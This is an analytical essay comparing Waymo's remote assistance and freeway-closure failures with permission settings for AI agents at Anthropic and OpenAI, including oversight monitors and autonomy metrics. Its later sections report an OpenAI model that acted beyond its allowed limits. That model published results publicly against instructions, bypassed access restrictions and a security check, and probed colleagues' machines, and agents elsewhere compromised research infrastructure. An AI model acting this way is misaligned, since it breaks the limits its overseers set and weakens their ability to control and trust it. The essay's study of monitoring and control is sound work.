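Waymo could still truthfully claim 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. An average weights each situation by how often it occurs, so a serious weakness in a rare situation changes it very little. Road workers would face nearly all of the added danger without the benefit of a safer ride.

The absence of collisions is limited evidence of safety. If 11 entries into closed lanes led to no collision, the true chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as 24% (at 95% confidence). Even that upper limit assumes the entries were independent, but the three cars on Route 101 entered the same closure.

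Waymo could argue that keeping its cars off freeways could also reduce safety, if people who would have taken a Waymo drive themselves instead. That would be a good argument if its cars were safer than human drivers on freeways as a whole. Showing this would require data from freeways, and the company could avoid much of the conflict by returning first to stretches or hours without construction. Its experience after 6 November suggests that it could not yet reliably identify such stretches or hours.

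Outside experts think the cars have trouble understanding context. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco said that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road and often still not understand the context. Clubic, citing an interview in The Verge, reports that Koopman links the problem to Waymo's move to "end-to-end" AI, which learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. He thinks Waymo has had trouble since then with subtle details such as a gap between two cones. Such a system may respond wrongly when something familiar appears in an unfamiliar setting. If he is right, training on more closures will help with the layouts in the new examples, but may not help with the next unusual one.

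### What remote assistants control

According to Waymo, a car sometimes contacts the company's human Remote Assistance team for more information about its surroundings, and the team supplies "information and suggestions" while the car continues to drive itself.

| Party | What it can do | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| The driving system | Steers, brakes, chooses a path, requests help | Where the fleet may operate |
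| Remote Assistance | Looks through the cameras, answers the car's questions, helps it route round an obstruction or turn in several movements | The driving itself |
| Event Response | Manages disruptive incidents and deals with police and firefighters | Recovery of the car |
| Roadside Assistance | Goes to the car and retrieves it | Help from a distance |
| Rider | Requests a stop, changes the destination, calls for support | The choice of where the car can stop safely |

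Assistants can also play recorded messages through the car's outside speakers, for example to ask another driver to back up.

In the terms used earlier, the assistant has some authority over a decision but none over the steering, and so cannot be responsible for catching the car's errors second by second. This avoids the hardest part of a takeover, because an assistant who has not been following the journey does not have to take control of a moving car. A poor connection delays the assistant's answer, but the car's own system stays in control.

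Freeway speed also limits what a remote assistant can do. A car stopped in front of a fallen tree on a city street can wait for an answer. A car travelling at 65 mph on a freeway covers about 290 metres in the ten seconds an assistant might need to look at the scene and reply. If it slows down to gain time, faster traffic comes up behind it. The June remedy added more remote assistance for cars that had entered a freeway construction zone, but this helps only after the car, or someone watching it, detects a problem.

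### When many cars need help at once

Remote assistance is economical because cars seldom need it at the same moment, but a power cut that turns off traffic lights across a city makes many cars need it at once. Waymo's cars shut down in the San Francisco outage of December 2025, according to CBS News. San Diego's public transport authority cited the outage when it opposed Waymo's expansion there, fearing that stalled cars could block streets and trolley tracks. The CPUC ruled that this was not a valid ground for protest, since the DMV is responsible for safe operation on the road. But in May 2026 CPUC staff asked Waymo for its procedures for protecting riders during major disruptions, and the company described its response teams, operational measures and messages to riders.

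An example with invented numbers shows how a problem that affects many cars at once can overwhelm a staff that is normally large enough. If each car in a fleet of 600 needs help once every two hours, the fleet sends 5 requests a minute. Ten assistants who each handle one request a minute can answer 10 a minute, so they are busy only half the time.

Now the traffic lights fail, and 300 of the cars request help at once. At 10 a minute, the assistants need 30 minutes to answer them all. If they take the requests in order, a car waits about 15 minutes on average, and the last one waits half an hour. Meanwhile the other 300 cars still send their usual 2.5 requests a minute, so the queue shrinks by only 7.5 a minute and lasts 40 minutes. It lasts much longer if the outage increases the number of new requests:

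| New requests per minute | Time to clear a queue of 300 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 minutes |
| 2.5 | 40 minutes |
| 5 | 1 hour |
| 8 | 2½ hours |
| 10 or more | Never |

Requests for help are likely to increase, because a car waiting in a junction holds up the cars behind it, and some of those may also be driverless and need help. The queue of requests can then grow even if no more traffic lights fail.

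Tripling the staff to 30 would clear the original 300 requests in ten minutes, but those assistants would be idle five-sixths of the time on an ordinary day. Cars could instead request help less readily when the queue is long. Under the earlier rule for alerts, if a missed request is 100 times as bad as a needless one, a car should request help when the chance that it needs help is above about 1%. If a 15-minute wait makes each needless request 15 times as bad, the threshold rises to 15 / 115, or about 13%. A car that estimates a 5% chance that it can't cross a dark junction safely should then request help on a normal day and cross by itself during the outage.

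That reasoning holds only if the car estimates its own chances soundly, and the closed lanes show that its judgement can be badly wrong. The threshold also has to stay low where a mistake could kill somebody. If the car cannot cross safely without help, it should pull over out of the way before it joins the queue, so that its wait disrupts other road users less.

Assistants could answer the most urgent requests first, such as those from cars on tram tracks or near a fire station. This would not shorten the average wait, but the cars that do the most harm when stopped would move sooner. Requests from freeways would need the same priority. Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May. If such cars requested help during a city-wide outage, they could not safely wait behind 300 others.

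One answer could also serve many cars. If all 300 need to know whether to treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, one supervisor can decide for the whole fleet, and assistants can deal with the junctions where something else is wrong. This saves a lot of work, but a wrong answer would cause the same error at every junction instead of just one.

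## AI agents for software and research: permissions that follow capability

A Waymo supervisor who decides how the whole fleet should treat traffic lights that are out approves hundreds of actions with one answer. People who use AI agents often give even broader permission, for actions that nobody has listed beforehand. Here, an agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. A person sets the task, the agent plans and carries out the steps, and permission settings determine which steps need the person's approval.

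By default, Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, requires its user to approve each action. If the user turns on full auto-approve, the agent acts without waiting for approval, and the user can interrupt it. In the terms used for the delivery robot, this moves the agent from the verified level of autonomy to the supervised level. Here the user makes the change, whereas in gated exploration the robot proposes it.

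Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People made most of the planning decisions, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

### How approval changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but for agents that customers had built on Claude, they had a sample of 998,481 separate actions that they could not link into sessions. Privacy rules kept them from reading the underlying records, so Claude judged things like how complex a task was and whether a person was involved.

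People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

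The switch to auto-approve could explain the whole increase only if the two ways of working differed enormously. Let a be the interruption rate with auto-approve and m the rate without it. If sessions of both kinds have the same number of turns, then

0.2a + 0.8m = 5%

0.4a + 0.6m = 9%

which gives a = 21% and m = 1%. A twentyfold difference seems too large, so experienced users probably also interrupt more for other reasons. Anthropic suggests that they may take on harder tasks or be better at recognising when to intervene.

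More interruptions do not necessarily mean that users catch more errors. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns, but nobody measured how many turns needed correcting.

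People were involved in 87% of the actions that customer-built agents took on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them, so close checking is least common on the hardest tasks. Software is easier to check than most work, since a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Lawyers or doctors who adopted the same habits would find errors harder to spot.

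### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also hand a decision back by stopping to ask a question. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to request missing passwords or access in 12%, and to get approval or confirmation in 11%. Nearly half of the stops were about how to do the task, and fewer than a quarter were about what the agent was allowed to do.

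Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Claude asks more often on harder tasks, which Anthropic sees as a sign that the model has some awareness of its own uncertainty, though it concedes that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions. The increase could reflect good judgement, or simply a tendency to ask more in longer tasks. A direct test would compare how often the agent fails when it asks with how often it fails when it carries on.

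### Better models or more trusting users

An agent may work alone for longer because the model has improved or because people trust it more. In Claude Code, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds over the same period.

This rise was smooth even though new models came out during it. Anthropic argues that capability alone would have made the figure jump with each release, so growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product must have contributed. That is reasonable, but capability may still explain much of the rise. People need time to discover what a new model can do, so a gain they discover over several weeks would look the same as growing trust. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of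 users doubled, which suggests the mix of users also matters.

The comparison of new and experienced users is similarly ambiguous. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to use auto-approve from the start. They also reached their 750th session late in the period, when newer models were available. To separate the causes, researchers could compare new users just before a release with new users just after it. A jump in auto-approve use between these groups would suggest that the model or its reputation was the cause. If use rises only as each person gains experience, that would suggest growing trust instead.

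Usage by Anthropic's own staff is better evidence that the models improved, because the staff presumably already knew the product well. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, the staff too may have learned to write better instructions, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

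Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic notes that this is not directly comparable with the length of turns. More importantly, the estimate is for a 50% success rate, and a user who withholds permission from a system that fails half the time isn't wasting a capability. Greater ability also doesn't oblige anyone to grant more authority under Flemisch and colleagues' rule.

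### How much research the agents lead

AI companies also use agents to develop new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares this to how employees gain responsibility. A newcomer fixes a fault someone else has described, a more experienced employee receives a goal and designs the approach, and the most senior employees decide which problems are worth working on.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed public measures of how far this has gone. One is an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes four of the levels:

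| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | AI is not involved |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a general instruction, and a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, develops and tests a solution and puts it into use without a person |

The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

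Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, based on internal messages and other work records. If the models wrongly rated one in ten pieces of AL3 work as AL4, the true share at AL4 in August would be about 19%. The same error would also have inflated the February figure, which was below 1%. A constant bias therefore cannot explain much of the rise unless there was very little AL3 work in February, but a growing bias could. For example, agents may now write more of the records, and may understate how much people contributed. People could check this by rating a random sample of records from both months without knowing which month each came from.

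At AL4, software can do most of the approving, while people set its rules and judge the few cases it sends them. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human. Because the same monitor checks every agent, an error in it could affect all of them at once.

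Outsiders have had trouble checking Anthropic's evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February risk report and judged that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic gave METR much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, including that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other developers go faster.

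### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September that it had built what it calls an automated research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge ideas and results, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output.

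Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the figures exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. They also cover only work of up to one day, while the definition of the intern includes work of several days, which presumably needs more help.

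OpenAI's figure and Anthropic's 26% are hard to compare. A task in which a researcher intervened once could still count as AL4 on Anthropic's scale, because a person supervises at that level. Researchers may also intervene for different reasons, such as when the agent can't continue or when they notice a promising result and change the plan. Classifying the reasons for intervening, as Anthropic did for Claude Code, would make OpenAI's figure more useful.

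By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day a human researcher worked. A researcher who only supervised would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. Researchers also have other things to do, so a given agent must have run unwatched most of the time.

### A model paused and restored

OpenAI had already needed to take back permissions from one model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but it had also done things its users had not allowed, which tests before deployment had not revealed.

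In one case, the model had instructions to report its benchmark results only on the company's Slack. Under the benchmark's rules, entrants were to publish on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed those rules, bypassing a restriction on outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it in theirs. In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted, and worked around a security check that had blocked it.

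Approving actions one at a time gave poor protection here, because each step could look acceptable when the whole sequence was not. Long tasks also give the agent more chances to make mistakes. If the user would have refused one action in 10,000, a session of 100 actions has about a 1% chance of including at least one such action, and a session of 10,000 has a 63% chance. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. Because this degradation develops during a single task, a user who checked the agent's work in the first hour could be wrong about its work in the tenth.

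After these incidents the company paused internal use. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain instructions for longer. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model had explored other machines without a good reason and had tried and failed to reach some belonging to other employees. OpenAI restored limited access on this evidence. By the time of the post, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

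The post attributes each of these decisions to "we". It names no committee or outside reviewer and gives no threshold the model had to meet, whereas Waymo's recall filing states which internal body met and on which day. It also omits the number of replays and the share of actions caught. Testing safeguards on the incidents that inspired them shows only that they work on known problems. The weeks without a serious incident are hard to interpret without a count of sessions. If there were 300 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as one serious incident per 100 sessions, by the rule used for insulin pumps.

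On the day the post appeared, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with many more restrictions and, for two weeks, paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. The company evidently still needed better safeguards outside internal use, although the incident does not show that the monitoring added for internal use had failed.

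In August, OpenAI restricted one model, Astra, because preliminary evidence suggested that it might have critical cyber capabilities. The following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the affected kind of training fell by 59.2%, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of that drop. The restriction therefore moved much of the work to other models, which is an improvement only if they are safer for that work.

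Anthropic also strengthened its containment and monitoring after incidents with its own models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes pacing within a company as decisions that put safety before speed when the two conflict. At both companies, the people who make those decisions also benefit from speed. The same was true at Waymo until California's regulator required it to prove its cars were ready to return to freeways.

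### Should a new model inherit permissions?

According to OpenAI, earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while the new one often kept trying. A permission may have been safe with an earlier model partly because that model stopped when blocked. The new model was more capable but less reliable at staying within its authority, and a higher score on programming tasks would not have shown this.

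Users therefore need to know how a new model behaves at the limits of its permissions, as well as how well it performs. Neither OpenAI's July post nor Anthropic's study of Claude Code describes telling users about this. The alerts from OpenAI's monitor concern a session already under way. A developer could give the old and new models the same tasks, with some necessary steps forbidden, and report how often each one stops, asks or tries to get around the restriction. Checking whether a medical update is compatible involves comparing the old and new models' answers, and this test would compare their actions in the same way. OpenAI discovered the change only through use, so it could not have announced it at the start, but it could have done so when it restored access.

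Cancelling all permissions with every release would be the most cautious policy, but users who had to approve hundreds of harmless actions again would soon do so without reading them, much as drivers learn to ignore needless alerts. Anthropic argues against requiring approval of every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making agents safer. The objection is sound, although Anthropic sells such an agent and has an interest in fewer interruptions.

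A narrower reset would require approval only for irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, and let a new model keep its predecessor's permissions for everything else. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents appeared irreversible. At that rate, users would have to approve about eight actions a day for an agent that takes 1,000. The publication on GitHub would have required approval, but a model that gets round restrictions may also get round an approval step, so the limits on what it can reach must not depend on its compliance.

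Individual users can't gather enough evidence to decide when the reset should end. As with Waymo's lane closures, showing a violation rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 sessions without a violation. Someone who runs five sessions a day would need 600 days, and by then the model would probably be obsolete. A developer can pool sessions from many users and reach that number quickly, if its monitors detect violations. The pooled result may still hide problems in unusual kinds of work, as Waymo's good average hid its trouble with closed lanes. A user whose agent handles payments or patient records therefore has reason to keep approving those actions manually for longer than the developer recommends.
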